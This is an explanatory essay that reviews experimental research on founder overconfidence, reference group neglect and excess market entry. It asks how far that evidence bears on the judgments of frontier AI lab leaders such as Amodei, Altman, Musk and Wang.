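# Founder overconfidence and excess market entry as evidence about AI lab leaders

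## The question, the terms and the people

Founder overconfidence is the tendency of people who start companies to overrate their chances, their standing among competitors or their control over events. Psychologists and economists have studied it since the 1980s, partly because it may help explain excess entry, in which more firms enter a market than it can support and the average entrant loses money. Most of this research deals with ordinary businesses. It may also be relevant to the frontier AI labs, the small and unusual group of companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, because founders still lead several of them.

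These founders say that the technology could be catastrophic, yet they also say that their own companies should build it, and Anthropic and OpenAI are still doing so. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, wrote the same weekend that development "should be slower than it otherwise could be", but not stopped, according to ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026).

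AI lab leaders may understand the danger better than most people and have good reason to think their own companies reduce it. Or they may be overrating themselves, as founders of restaurants and software firms often do, but with more at stake. Research on founders could help decide between these explanations, but only if it measures the judgment in dispute.

### Three judgments

A lab leader makes at least three separate judgments. The own-success judgment is about whether the firm will do well. The world-risk judgment is about whether AI will go badly for everyone. The own-effect judgment is about whether the firm's participation makes a bad outcome less likely. A leader can be right about one and badly wrong about another. The case for building something one thinks is dangerous depends almost entirely on the own-effect judgment.

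Statements from Meta, which runs a large AI lab inside an existing company, illustrate how the judgments differ. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) describes the company's bet of more than $100 billion on AI and a warning from its chief financial officer that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". That warning concerns own success. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, made a statement about world risk when he wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control over AI that improves itself without constraint. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) reports that Wang also urged the industry to leave its "default path" and build technology that gives people more agency. This is close to an own-effect judgment, but it expresses an aim and doesn't estimate whether the world is safer with Meta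 in the race than without it.

Nearly all research on founders measures only own success, because researchers can ask founders for their odds of success, wait a few years and count the firms that survive. They cannot score a world-risk judgment this way, since there is only one world and the catastrophe has not happened. Own effect is even harder to score, because researchers would have to compare the actual world with one in which the lab never existed.

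Even so, founders who misjudge their own chance of success can also misjudge their own effect on risk. Let *s* be the chance that a new lab reaches the frontier and stays there, *b* the amount by which it then lowers the risk of catastrophe, and *c* the amount by which one more competitor raises that risk whether or not the lab succeeds. The lab is expected to reduce the risk by *s* × *b* − *c*. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a founder believes *s* is 50%, *b* is 4 percentage points and *c* is 1 point. Founding the lab would then cut the risk by 1 point. If the true *s* is 20%, it would instead raise the risk by 0.2 points. The founder in this example is right about AI and has made only the usual mistake of overestimating the firm's chances. How much this mistake matters depends on *b* and *c*, and founder research provides no evidence about either.

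### What "overconfidence" covers

"Overconfidence" has at least three meanings. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) distinguish these meanings, which they found researchers had routinely treated as one.

Overestimation is thinking that your own performance or chance of success is higher than it is. Professional golfers typically believe they sink about 75% of six-foot putts, but the average is closer to 55%, according to *Overconfidence*, a chapter of an online course in behavioural economics. Overplacement is thinking that you rank higher among others than you do. The same chapter reports that 93% of American drivers rate themselves better than average. Overprecision is being surer of an estimate than its accuracy warrants. When people give a range that they are 90% sure contains the length of the Nile, it contains the true figure only about half the time.

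A person can show one form of overconfidence without another. A golfer, for example, can overestimate their own putting and still think most other golfers are better. Moore and Healy found that on difficult tasks, people tend to overestimate their performance but rank themselves too low relative to others. So evidence that founders overestimate their performance is not evidence of overplacement. By Moore and Healy's count, about 64% of empirical studies of overconfidence examined overestimation, 31% overprecision and only 5% overplacement, though a search for "better-than-average" found another 146 articles.

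Moore and Healy describe a measurement problem that also applies to founders. Most studies of overestimation ask how sure a person is of a single answer, for instance that absinthe is a liqueur and not a precious stone. Someone who is too sure has overrated both their own performance and the accuracy of their knowledge, and we cannot separate the two errors using that one number. A survey that asks founders for the chance that their firm will succeed has the same form. A founder who says 95% may think too highly of the firm or of the forecast. The second error, overprecision, is more interesting for world risk, because a leader who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and a leader who puts it at 90% could both be making it.

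Protte (2025), in *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance*, reviews an objection by the economists Jean-Pierre Benoît and Juan Dubra that many findings of overplacement show only "apparent" overconfidence. For example, suppose that 50 of 100 drivers are careful and never crash, that 20 of the 50 careless ones crash in a given year, and that nobody knows at the start which kind of driver they are. At the end of the year, 80 drivers have a clean record, and 50 of those 80 are careful. Each of the 80 can reasonably conclude that they are probably in the better half, so 80% of drivers place themselves above the median without reasoning badly. A founder whose early results were good is in much the same position as a driver with a clean record. Some later experiments still find overconfidence under Benoît and Dubra's stricter criteria, so the objection weakens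 the older evidence but does not refute it.

Optimism bias is expecting better outcomes for oneself than the evidence supports, as when a couple who know the divorce rate put their own chance of divorce near zero. Most of this research is about personal outcomes like these, not catastrophes that strike everyone. Nor should we assume that people always underestimate the risk of such catastrophes. Moore and Healy cite studies in which people overestimated low-probability risks, including that of injury in a terrorist attack.

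Illusion of control is overrating how far one's own actions determine an outcome. A gambler who throws the dice hard to get a high number has this illusion. It is most relevant to the own-effect judgment, since a lab leader who claims to make AI safer is claiming some control over how AI turns out. But people can want control without overrating how much they have. In Protte's experiment, participants voted on whether a knowledge test or a lottery should decide who got a bonus. Nearly three-quarters chose the test, and some of them said they preferred the result to depend on their own actions. A person might start a company for that reason while judging the odds accurately. Founding a lab is therefore, on its own, weak evidence of what the founder believes.

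### Reference group and reference class

Two different errors have nearly identical names. Reference group neglect is forgetting that rivals also chose to compete because they think they are skilled. Reference-class neglect is forecasting from the details of one's own case while ignoring how similar cases turned out.

A good cook who opens a restaurant can make two different mistakes. One is reference group neglect, in which the cook expects to beat the other restaurants on the street and forgets that the owners of these competitors also went into business because they could cook. The other is reference-class neglect, in which the cook predicts from the menu, the rent and the location that the restaurant will thrive, and never asks how many new restaurants close within a few years. The reference class here is those past cases, most of them in other towns and none of them competitors. Psychologists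 call a forecast from the plan at hand the inside view, and a forecast from the statistics of similar cases the outside view.

Reference group neglect and reference class neglect also have different remedies. The cook would need to study the neighbours to judge how strong they are, and would still need closure statistics to learn how often such businesses close. Founders of AI labs can make either mistake. A founder neglects the reference group by entering because the existing labs seem careless, without noticing that the founders of those labs once thought the same about somebody else. A founder who trusts a safety plan because its details look sound, without asking how often such plans have survived commercial pressure in other industries, has neglected the reference class.

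### Who the leaders are

Some lab leaders founded the company they lead, and others accepted a post at an existing company. Leadership posts changed hands often in 2026.

Amodei and Altman cofounded Anthropic and OpenAI, respectively, and still run them. Elon Musk founded xAI, which merged with his rocket company SpaceX and took the name SpaceXAI in July 2026 (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). Musk holds 84% of the votes at SpaceX, according to Parekh (2026), *AI: SpaceX + Tesla, the Mega-Merger Roadmap*. He said in October that SpaceX and Tesla were exploring a merger, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk signals Tesla and SpaceX could merge*. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, now leads Safe Superintelligence, which had no product when Nvidia took a substantial stake in it in July (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). In August, Globes'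 *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that the company had raised $7 billion in total.

Google DeepMind is no longer clearly led by either a founder or an appointed manager. Demis Hassabis, who cofounded DeepMind, stepped down as chief executive in August 2026 to become its chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. He still works on DeepMind's strategy. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, an appointed manager, took over daily operations and the development of the Gemini models, and answers to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

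The other appointed leaders who matter most are Wang at Meta and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Wang is also a mixed case, because he cofounded the data company Scale AI before joining Meta. Appointed leaders also become founders. Nolan notes that Jeff Dean left Google after 27 years, most recently as its chief scientist, to cofound a company that aims to automate research.

The distinction matters because of selection effects, which are patterns produced by who ends up in a group, not by any change in the people in it. For example, professional basketball players are tall because teams pick tall people, not because playing makes them grow. If founders overrate their chances mainly because people with modest expectations never start companies, appointed leaders need not share the trait, since they were selected differently. If running a company under pressure causes the overestimate,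 appointed leaders should show it too.

The two groups sound much alike on world risk. Pachocki called for "extreme caution" in a September essay, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Warns No One Is Ready for AI's Next Leap* (2026), and Wang's warning in November was at least as stark as Altman's. This is weak evidence, because it comes from a handful of people who work in one industry and read one another's posts, but it suggests that alarm about AI is not limited to founders.

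### From founders in general to one founder

Even if researchers proved that founders as a group overrate their firms' chances, this would give only a starting expectation about an individual founder such as Amodei or Musk. Direct evidence about that person could outweigh it.

The group average should count for more when founders differ little from one another and when the direct evidence about the individual is weak. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that founders overestimate their chance of success by 30 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points between founders. One founder's past forecasts suggest an overestimate of only 5 points, with a standard error of 10. If both sources of variation follow a bell curve, the weight on the personal record is 20² / (20² + 10²), or 0.8, and the best estimate of this founder's error is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 10 points. If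 the record were thinner, with a standard error of 40, its weight would fall to 0.2 and the estimate would rise to 25 points.

The calculation assumes that the group evidence and the personal evidence concern the same judgment, but for lab leaders they often do not. Li (2024), a poster from Berkeley's business school, tested whether people who are overconfident at one task are also overconfident at others, using baseball forecasts, pattern puzzles and weight guesses. Overestimation and overplacement were not stable across tasks; overprecision might be, depending on how the researchers asked. The participants were not founders, and the tasks were small. Still, if overrating oneself at puzzles does little to predict overrating oneself at baseball forecasts, then a leader's inflated hopes for a company are weak evidence that the leader is wrong about world risk, and they do not show whether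 the leader overestimates or underestimates that risk.

Good direct evidence would include dated forecasts that have since come true or failed, and choices that required the leader to give something up. Public statements are weaker evidence because leaders make them to investors, regulators and recruits. The audience now also includes public shareholders, since according to Parekh both SpaceX and Anthropic sold shares to the public in 2026. A stated probability of disaster may be a sincere estimate, but it may also be partly a message to one of these groups, and a listener can't tell which from the number alone.

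## The experiment that linked overconfidence to market entry

Many new businesses fail, and people may keep starting them for at least three reasons. Some apparent failures may be firms that made a quick profit and left. Some founders may expect to lose but pay for a small chance of a very large win. Others may be wrong about their rivals or their own ability. Business records are rarely enough to separate these explanations, because they show who entered and who failed but not what the founders believed. In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), Camerer and Lovallo therefore built a small market in a laboratory, where they could measure beliefs directly. Much of the later experimental work on overconfidence and market entry built on their result.

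### The game

Camerer and Lovallo ran eight sessions of 12 to 16 students. At the start of each round they announced the market's capacity, *c*, which was two, four, six or eight places. The students then decided simultaneously whether to enter. Those who stayed out kept a $10 stake. The *c* highest-ranked entrants shared $50, with the largest share going to the top rank, and every other entrant lost $10. With four places, for example, the winners gained $20, $15, $10 and $5.

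Each session had 24 rounds. Chance determined the ranks in 12 of them, and skill determined the ranks in the other 12. Two sessions tested skill with brain teasers, and the other six used a trivia quiz about sports and current events. Students took the test only after making all their entry decisions, so they had to guess how they would rank and could not learn from earlier rounds whether they had guessed well.

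If *E* students enter, and *E* is at least *c*, the total profit of all the entrants in dollars is

50 − 10(*E* − *c*).

Suppose there are four places and 11 students enter. Seven of them lose $10 each, and the total is 50 − 70 = −$20.

The total reaches zero when *E* is *c* + 5. Up to that point, a student who expects to be an average entrant does not lose by entering. If everyone were indifferent to risk and thought themselves average, we would expect *c* + 4 or *c* + 5 entrants and a total profit of $10 or $0. Bolger, Pulford and Colman (2008) note in *Market entry decisions* that the number of entrants quickly approaches such an equilibrium in most games of this kind. A total well below zero suggests that too many people have entered.

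### More entry when skill decides

The average total profit was $16.87 a round when chance set the ranks and −$1.56 when skill did. Each losing entrant cost the group $10, so these totals correspond to about 3.3 losing entrants a round under chance and 5.2 under skill. Betting on their own skill therefore drew in roughly two more losing students a round.

The chance rounds serve as a control for attitudes to risk. Students who enjoy gambling should enter often in both kinds of round, but these students were slightly cautious in the chance rounds, which left the entrants with a comfortable profit. A taste for long shots can't explain why the same people entered more when skill decided the outcome. Country-level data also count against the lottery-ticket explanation. *Delusions of Grandeur and Their Benefits (and Hazards)* (2026) finds little evidence that risk tolerance, lottery sales or fear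 of failure explain how much entrepreneurship a country has. The strongest predictor was the share of people who say they have the ability to start a business. This is only a correlation, and some of those people may be right about their ability.

Another possibility is that students entered the skill rounds because they failed to foresee how many others would do the same. Camerer and Lovallo called this a "blind spot" and tested for it by paying students for correct forecasts of the number of entrants. If a student forecasts *F* entrants, the profit that the student expects the average entrant to make is

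(50 − 10(*F* − *c*)) / *F*.

With four places and a forecast of 11 entrants, the average profit per entrant is −$1.82. If blind spots caused the extra entry, students would forecast fewer rivals in the skill rounds and so expect a higher average profit there. Overconfident students would instead forecast many entrants and expect the average entrant to do badly, but enter anyway because they expected to do better than average.

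Camerer and Lovallo found the overconfident pattern. Most students forecast the number of entrants without bias, and in the sessions with the most entry, about 85% of the students expected the average entrant to lose money in the skill rounds. They entered anyway. In Moore and Healy's classification, this is overplacement.

A market can become badly overcrowded even if entrants overrate their chances only modestly. With four places, a winner gains $12.50 on average, if the four winning ranks are equally likely, and a loser pays $10. A student who is indifferent to risk should therefore enter if the chance of winning is above 10 / 22.5, or 44%. If 11 students enter, their average chance is 4 / 11, or 36%, and together they lose $20. To produce this result, they need to overrate their chances by only about 8 percentage points on average. Cautious students would need to overrate theirs by more.

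### Volunteers and their rivals

Founders choose to compete, whereas most participants in an experiment don't know beforehand what they will be doing. Camerer and Lovallo made four of their eight sessions more like the founders' situation by telling students in the invitation that sports and current-events trivia would determine their earnings, and that those who were very good might earn a considerable sum.

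Suppose a student who knows a lot about sport volunteers for such a session. Everyone else in the room has read the same invitation, so knowledge that would put the student near the top of an ordinary group may only put them in the middle of this one. The student should therefore be more reluctant to enter the skill rounds. But the volunteers' average total profit was $13.96 in the chance rounds and −$13.13 in the skill rounds. They made a profit in only 3 of their 48 skill rounds according to the paper's table, or 4 according to its discussion.

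In the sessions without this invitation, the corresponding averages were $19.79 and $10.83. Ranking entrants by skill instead of chance thus added about 0.9 losing entrants a round in these sessions and 2.7 among volunteers. Camerer and Lovallo attributed the difference to "reference group neglect."

They also predicted, without testing it, that this neglect would grow as winners advance through successive contests. Each win adds to a person's record of success but also leads to stronger opponents. Someone who notices only the record will become more and more overconfident.

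In *Confidence snowballing and relative performance feedback*, Murad and Starmer (2021) later tested a version of this prediction on 384 students in Nottingham. Groups of four students looked at pairs of circles for one second and judged which contained more dots. After each of the first two stages, the top two students in one group joined the top two from another, and the bottom pairs combined in the same way. Before every stage, students chose between a payment for finishing in the top half of their group and a series of lotteries with known odds. The odds at which they switched showed how likely they thought they were to finish in the top half.

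Some students learned their own result and that their new rivals had achieved the same one. Half of any group must finish in the top half, so these students' average confidence of finishing there should have stayed at about 50%. Among those who had won twice, it rose from 51% to 61%. It rose by 16 points among two-time winners who did not know how the experimenters had formed the new groups, but some increase was reasonable for them because they had no reason to think the competition had become harder. Murad and Starmer could not clearly establish how much of the information about rivals the better-informed students had used, but these students had certainly not used all of it.

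Students who lost twice and knew about their rivals became about 10 points less confident. In business, losers often leave, so those who remain after a series of contests may be mostly people whose confidence has grown. However, the Nottingham students didn't decide whether to enter a market, and Murad and Starmer deliberately chose a task that students had little experience of and took little pride in. Their result supports the prediction about beliefs, but it doesn't show how many extra entrants those beliefs would produce.

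### How well the result holds up

The original experiment's statistical test overstates the evidence. It puts the probability that luck would produce so large a gap between skill and chance rounds at less than one in a thousand, but it treats 96 pairs of rounds as separate observations. The rounds in a session came from the same 12 to 16 people, who made all of their decisions before learning anything about their rank, so one unusually confident group would produce 12 unprofitable rounds. There were only eight groups, and the finding about volunteers depends on four of them.

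Six of the eight sessions, including all four with volunteers, consisted entirely of men. The quiz was about sport and news, and the effect may differ for other topics or harder questions. Without feedback, a student who misjudged their rank would repeat the same mistake for 12 rounds, whereas a founder can learn from early customers and leave the market. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the decision to start a firm than about the decision to continue.

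Danková and Servátka (2019), in *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, repeated the experiment with equal numbers of men and women. The first version had 118 students in New Zealand and followed the original closely, but used mazes instead of brain teasers. The second had 112 students in the Czech Republic, who added numbers, a task at which men and women perform about equally well. The table shows the average number of losing entrants per round in all three experiments, calculated from the profits.

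| Experiment | Sessions | Chance ranks | Skill ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camerer and Lovallo | Ordinary | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| Camerer and Lovallo | Volunteers | 3.6 | 6.3 |
| Danková and Servátka, New Zealand | Ordinary | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Danková and Servátka, New Zealand | Volunteers | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Danková and Servátka, Czech Republic | Ordinary | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Danková and Servátka, Czech Republic | Volunteers | 2.9 | 3.0 |

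Every row has more losers under skill, but the differences in the replications were small. Average profit in New Zealand was $29.28 under chance and $26.14 under skill, a gap that could easily be due to luck. When Danková and Servátka excluded two sessions whose rounds were not properly comparable, they found weak support for the original result. They found no clear difference in the Czech Republic.

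The New Zealand figures imply a standard error of about $2.40 on a fall of about $3.10, so they are compatible with no effect and also with a true fall of nearly $8, but not with the original fall of more than $18. This calculation again treats rounds as independent, so the real uncertainty is greater, but the effect was probably still much smaller in New Zealand than in the original experiment.

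Volunteering did not increase entry in either replication. In New Zealand it reduced entry, because women entered in 43% of their decisions in ordinary sessions and 27% in volunteer sessions, while men entered in 45% and 48%, respectively. The women who volunteered scored lower on the quiz than the men who volunteered, so their caution was sensible.

Danková and Servátka conclude that the link between overconfidence and excess entry does not extend to a population of both sexes. That explanation seems incomplete. If the original experiment had found a specifically male tendency, men in the replications should have entered noticeably more when ranks depended on skill than when they depended on chance, but there was no sign that skill ranks affected men more than women. It may also matter that the replications took place in different countries about two decades later and, unlike the original,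 had no sessions with business-school students. An earlier draft of *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry* described the outcome more mildly, as a partial replication.

The replications are also hard to treat as tests of reference group neglect, because the volunteers in New Zealand and the Czech Republic scored no better than the other students, so there was no stronger group of competitors to overlook. The original paper doesn't report scores, and its volunteers may not have been stronger either. They still entered too often, given how much money they lost, but it is less certain that reference group neglect was the reason.

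Evidence from outside universities is more favourable to the original claim. *Overconfidence, Misjudgment, and Market Entry* (2019) reports an experiment in Panama whose participants included full-time entrepreneurs, salespeople, business-school students and members of criminal gangs. Overconfidence helped determine who entered. Together, these studies make it likely that overconfidence can cause excess entry in some groups, but they do not provide a reliable estimate of the size of the effect. The especially large effect among volunteers, which would matter most for founders, has not reappeared.

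### A taste for betting on oneself

Even where people enter more when skill decides who wins, they may not be overrating themselves. A student in a chance round can work out the odds of winning from the number of places and the likely number of entrants. In a skill round, the odds also depend on the student's skill ranking, which is unknown. Economists call a bet with unknown probabilities ambiguous, and people usually avoid such bets when they can choose one with known odds.

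Heath and Tversky (1991), in *Preference and Belief*, found an exception. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject preferred betting on their own judgement to betting on a chance event they thought equally likely, and would even pay extra to do so. Heath and Tversky called this the competence hypothesis and suggested that it has to do with credit and blame. On this account, a student who knows about sport might enter a skill round even with an accurate idea of the odds, because winning at sports trivia is more satisfying than winning a draw.

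Grieco and Hogarth (2004), in *Excess entry, ambiguity seeking, and competence*, tried to separate this preference from overconfidence. Sixty students in Barcelona took an easy or a hard version of a 20-question test, and 52 of them then chose between gambles. One gamble gave a 50% chance of winning. In the other, a student's chance of winning equalled their percentile on the test, so someone who beat 70% of the group would win 70% of the time. Students chose the gamble on their own performance 47% of the time. A control group, who knew only that the second gamble had unknown odds, chose it 33% of the time.

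Students who took the hard test overestimated their scores by 2.4 questions on average, while those who took the easy one underestimated theirs by 1.8. Yet the two groups were about equally willing to bet on themselves. Grieco and Hogarth concluded that overconfidence did not affect the decision to bet. But they had measured how much students overestimated their scores, and the bet depended on rank.

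They did ask about rank at the end of the experiment, and the answers partly support their argument. The students' estimates implied an average winning chance of 58%, which was exactly the true average among those who had stayed to gamble. It was above 50% because weaker students had tended to drop out. The group therefore did not overrate its standing, although individuals were poor at judging their own position. But the students had seen their scores by then, so we can't be certain that these answers reflect what they believed when they first chose.

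The same experiment also tested for reference group neglect. After learning how many questions they had answered correctly, students who had taken the hard test bet on themselves less, and those who had taken the easy one bet more. Grieco and Hogarth regarded this as an error because a raw score doesn't show how anyone else did, but that seems too strict. A student who doesn't know how hard a test was can reasonably take a high score as some evidence of a high rank. In a later paper, they found that people's reactions to such scores were consistent with Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising beliefs given new evidence.

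A larger experiment supports both overconfidence and a preference for ambiguity as explanations of entry. In *The Impact of Overconfidence and Ambiguity Attitude on Market Entry*, Gutierrez, Åstebro and Obloj (2020) raised or lowered participants' confidence and recorded whether they entered games of skill and games of chance. Greater confidence increased entry only into games of skill, but participants also sought out ambiguity in those games regardless of their confidence. The experiment had 227 participants, and the preference for ambiguity accounted for 36% of the difference in entry between games of skill and games of chance, according to Todesco's *For Love of Ambiguity Entrepreneurs Kiss Toads That Will Never Become Princes*, a summary from Gutierrez's university.

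"Preference for ambiguity" may be a slightly misleading name for this. Moore and colleagues (2010) separated the appeal of relying on one's ability from the usual dislike of unknown odds and found that both affect choices. Participants preferred a lottery with known odds to the bet on ability when the uncertainty came from chance rather than from doubt about their ability. People seem to like being tested on something they are good at and to tolerate the unknown odds that come with it.

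This makes market entry weaker evidence of overconfidence. If 36% of the extra entry in a skill-based market comes from people who like to bet on themselves, attributing all of it to inflated beliefs overstates the bias by more than half. The 36% figure comes from one laboratory game and should not be applied to real firms. But enjoyment of hard technical problems, like the wish for control in Protte's experiment, could lead someone with a realistic view of the odds to start a company.

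### From the game to an AI lab

The experiment bears most directly on how people judge their own chances of success. It shows that people can see that a market is crowded, expect most entrants to lose, and still enter because they think they will be an exception. A lab leader who talks about fierce competition may therefore not have taken it into account when judging the lab's prospects. The leader may know how many rivals there are but misjudge how good they are.

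The comparison is still loose, because the students knew the market's capacity and the size of every prize, while nobody knows how many frontier labs the market can support. Founders must also persuade investors and engineers to join them, which may filter out some of the worst misjudgements.

The own-effect judgment somewhat resembles a skill round. A founder who expects to make AI safer by competing usually has to believe that the new lab would be more careful than its rivals, and reference group neglect could distort that belief about rank. But the students ranked themselves on trivia, puzzles and arithmetic, and found out at the end of the session whether they were right. No comparable test has established which lab is most careful, and participants in these experiments never had to judge their own conscientiousness.

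The most important difference is who a mistake harms. In Camerer and Lovallo's game, a student who stays out keeps the $10 whatever the others do, whereas an AI catastrophe would also harm people who had never founded, funded or worked for a lab.

A small change to the game shows why this matters. Suppose that 14 students play with four places, and that each entrant now costs everyone in the room 50 cents. Suppose also that chance sets the ranks, and that all the students judge their odds correctly and care only about their own money. Eight of them will enter. They make $10 between them from the market, but each of the 14 students, including the six who stayed out, loses $4 from the harm, for a total of $56. The room as a whole is $46 worse off, even though nobody was overconfident. Each entrant correctly judged that entering was profitable but ignored the cost to others. A lab founder could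 likewise forecast the company's prospects accurately and still leave everyone else worse off.

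## Why difficult tasks can reverse the effect

The students who crowded into Camerer and Lovallo's skill rounds expected to do better than their rivals, but on a hard enough task, most people expect to do worse. Moore and Healy cite an experiment in which students put their chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on native Amazon plants at only 6% on average, when the correct average, ties aside, is 50%. Making advanced AI safe is probably more like the Amazon quiz than sports trivia, so we can't assume that lab leaders overrate themselves relative to their rivals just because Camerer and Lovallo's entrants did.

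### Knowing less about others than about oneself

Moore and Healy's explanation, which doesn't depend on vanity, is that people finish a quiz with a rough idea of their own score and a much rougher idea of everyone else's. When evidence is poor, it makes sense for people to stay close to what they expected beforehand, so their guesses about others move less than their guesses about themselves.

Suppose a student expects everyone, herself included, to score 5 out of 10. After the quiz she has an impression of how well she did. She gives this impression a weight of 0.8 when guessing her own score and 0.5 when guessing other people's:

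own score = 5 + 0.8 × (impression − 5)

others' score = 5 + 0.5 × (impression − 5)

If everyone scores 9 and her impression is accurate, she guesses 8.2 for herself and 7 for the others. She underestimates her own score but thinks she beat people she tied with. If everyone scores 1, she guesses 1.8 for herself and 3 for the others. She overestimates her score but thinks she did worse than the others. Hard tasks therefore produce both overestimation and underplacement.

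Her impression depends on how easy the quiz was for everyone, how good she is compared with others, and how badly she misjudges her own score. The two weights differ because the first two factors affect her actual score, but only the first affects other people's. If the three factors account for 50%, 30% and 20% of the variation in impressions, respectively, the best weights are 0.8 for herself and 0.5 for others.

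Moore and Healy tested the theory on 82 students, who each took 18 ten-question trivia quizzes. They paid the students for accurate guesses of their own scores and the score of a randomly chosen earlier participant. The table shows the averages after each quiz but before the students saw the answers. Overplacement here is how far ahead students thought they were, minus how far ahead they were.

| Quiz | Actual score | Guess of own score | Overestimation | Overplacement |
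|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | 0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | 0.79 | −1.36 |

The results match the theory, and across all the quizzes the students slightly underplaced themselves. They had answered an advertisement headed "Tons o' Trivia", much as Camerer and Lovallo's volunteers had answered one about sports and current events. Yet the scores they predicted before each quiz averaged 5.36 both for themselves and for the other participant. This is another reason to doubt that volunteers generally forget that their rivals volunteered too.

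The reversal appears when comparing tasks rather than people. Within a single quiz, students who overestimated their scores more also tended to overplace themselves more, with an average correlation of 0.29. A later study summarised by IESE Insight found that people who wrongly think they are above average do so mainly because they overestimate their own performance. So a few very confident people may overestimate their performance and overplace themselves even on a task where most participants underplace themselves.

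Overprecision did not reverse. Students were about 90% sure of their ranges, but the ranges contained the true score only 73% of the time and were too narrow at every level of difficulty. Moore and Healy's theory doesn't explain this.

Grieco and Hogarth later tested the theory in four experiments. They found that it predicted how people estimated their own scores, but they found no overplacement, even on easy tasks. The evidence that people overestimate themselves on hard tasks is therefore stronger than the evidence that they overplace themselves on easy ones.

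### Entry into easy and hard markets

If people enter markets because they think they are better than others, easy markets should attract too many entrants and hard ones too few. Moore and Cain (2007), in *Overconfidence and underconfidence*, found that participants thought they were better than others at easy tasks, worse at hard ones and equal when chance decided the result. Too many people entered the easy contests, and 12 rounds of full feedback did not eliminate the excess entry.

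*What Competition?* (Moore, Oesch and Zietsma, 2007) studied founders, professionals who had considered starting a firm but hadn't, and participants in an entry experiment. All three groups based their decisions mainly on their own competence and paid relatively little attention to the strength of the competition. The *Overconfidence* chapter reports that in the experiment, too many people entered when the industry looked easy and too few when it looked hard. This fits people who consider whether they can do the task but forget that whatever makes it easy or hard for them does the same for everyone else.

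In the first experiment in *Making Sense of Overconfidence in Market Entry* (Cain, Moore and Haran, 2015), 160 people took an easy quiz and a hard quiz and then chose which one to compete on, in groups of 40. One competition had a $45 prize and the other a $90 prize. A draw decided each winner, and people who ranked higher among the entrants got more tickets.

Of the 160 participants, 107 chose the easy competition. When its prize was $90, 70% chose it, close to the two-thirds that would have equalized average winnings across the two competitions. When its prize was only $45, 64% still chose it, although one-third would have equalized winnings. Its entrants then won an average of $1.76 in expectation, compared with $6.21 in the hard competition. Participants had correctly predicted that the easy competition would be more crowded.

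The second experiment, with another 160 people, let participants stay out in return for a 10% chance of $15. The easy competition drew 103 people, the hard one drew 33, and 24 people stayed out. Half the participants had to estimate other people's scores and choices before choosing for themselves, but this barely changed how many entered the easy competition. Cain and colleagues concluded that people who think about their competitors often still misjudge them.

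"Excess entry" has a weaker meaning here than in Camerer and Lovallo's game, because nobody paid to enter. Too many people chose the easy competition over the hard one, but the average entrant did not lose money. In the second experiment, even when the easy competition had the smaller prize, its average entrant could expect roughly $1.84, compared with $1.50 for staying out.

The 33 people who chose the hard quiz are probably the closest match to the founders of AI labs. On average, they believed they had answered 5.3 questions correctly when they had answered 2.3. But they correctly believed they had outscored the average participant, though they put their lead at about 0.2 points when it was about 0.4. Cain and colleagues argue that this kind of self-selection is how entrepreneurs stay confident in difficult fields, since people who feel inferior go elsewhere.

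Bolger and colleagues had 96 participants play 24 rounds of a game that, according to Medical Xpress (2008), involved deciding whether to open restaurants. Skill affected the payoffs in half of the rounds. Participants' confidence in their own ability, regardless of how it compared with anyone else's, appeared to drive excess entry. In Cain and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, people's beliefs about their rank predicted which competition they chose, while beliefs about their scores predicted it less well or not at all.

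Bolger and colleagues manipulated confidence, which gives better evidence of cause than a correlation would. Cain and colleagues varied difficulty, which pushes overestimation and overplacement in opposite directions and so makes them easier to tell apart. But everyone in their first experiment, and half of the people in the second, reported their beliefs only after choosing, and may have adjusted those beliefs to justify the choice. The safest assumption is that either overestimation or overplacement can lead someone into a market. A founder could enter because they believe they can solve the problem, without also believing they are better than their competitors.

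Cain and colleagues also compared 118 American industries. They asked 277 people at Carnegie Mellon University how well they understood what it takes to run a successful business in each, and matched the answers to records of new firms. The ten industries that seemed easiest, which included food stores and restaurants, averaged 568 new firms a year for every 10,000 existing ones. The ten that seemed hardest, which included mining and forestry, averaged 271. The relationship held after adjusting for perceived barriers to entry such as start-up costs. However, people may think an industry is easy because they see many new firms in it, and a high rate of entry is not necessarily excessive.

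### When most people can reasonably rank themselves above average

Moore and Healy's student reasons sensibly but misjudges her rank because she lacks information. In *Apparent Overconfidence*, Benoît and Dubra (2011) apply similar reasoning to whole groups. The example of careful and careless drivers illustrated their argument for an easy task, where most people get favorable evidence about their own ability.

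Hard tasks have the opposite effect. Suppose that 50 of 100 engineers are good and 50 are poor, but none of them knows which kind they are. They all take a test so hard that only 20 pass, all of them good. Of the 80 who fail, 30 are good and 50 are poor, so each should put their chance of being in the better half at 37.5%. Eighty per cent of the group therefore rank themselves below the median, even though they have all reasoned correctly from their results.

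We can distinguish this from real bias by asking people how sure they are. The 80 who failed say 37.5% and the 20 who passed say 100%, which averages to 50%. If the average were well above 50%, the group as a whole would be overconfident. Murad and Starmer used lottery choices to make this kind of measurement.

*A Proper Test of Overconfidence* (Benoît, Dubra and Moore, 2008) reports two experiments designed to meet the stricter standard, and the data from both were consistent with a rational model. But according to Protte, later experiments did find overconfidence by that standard, including one by Benoît himself and coauthors in 2014.

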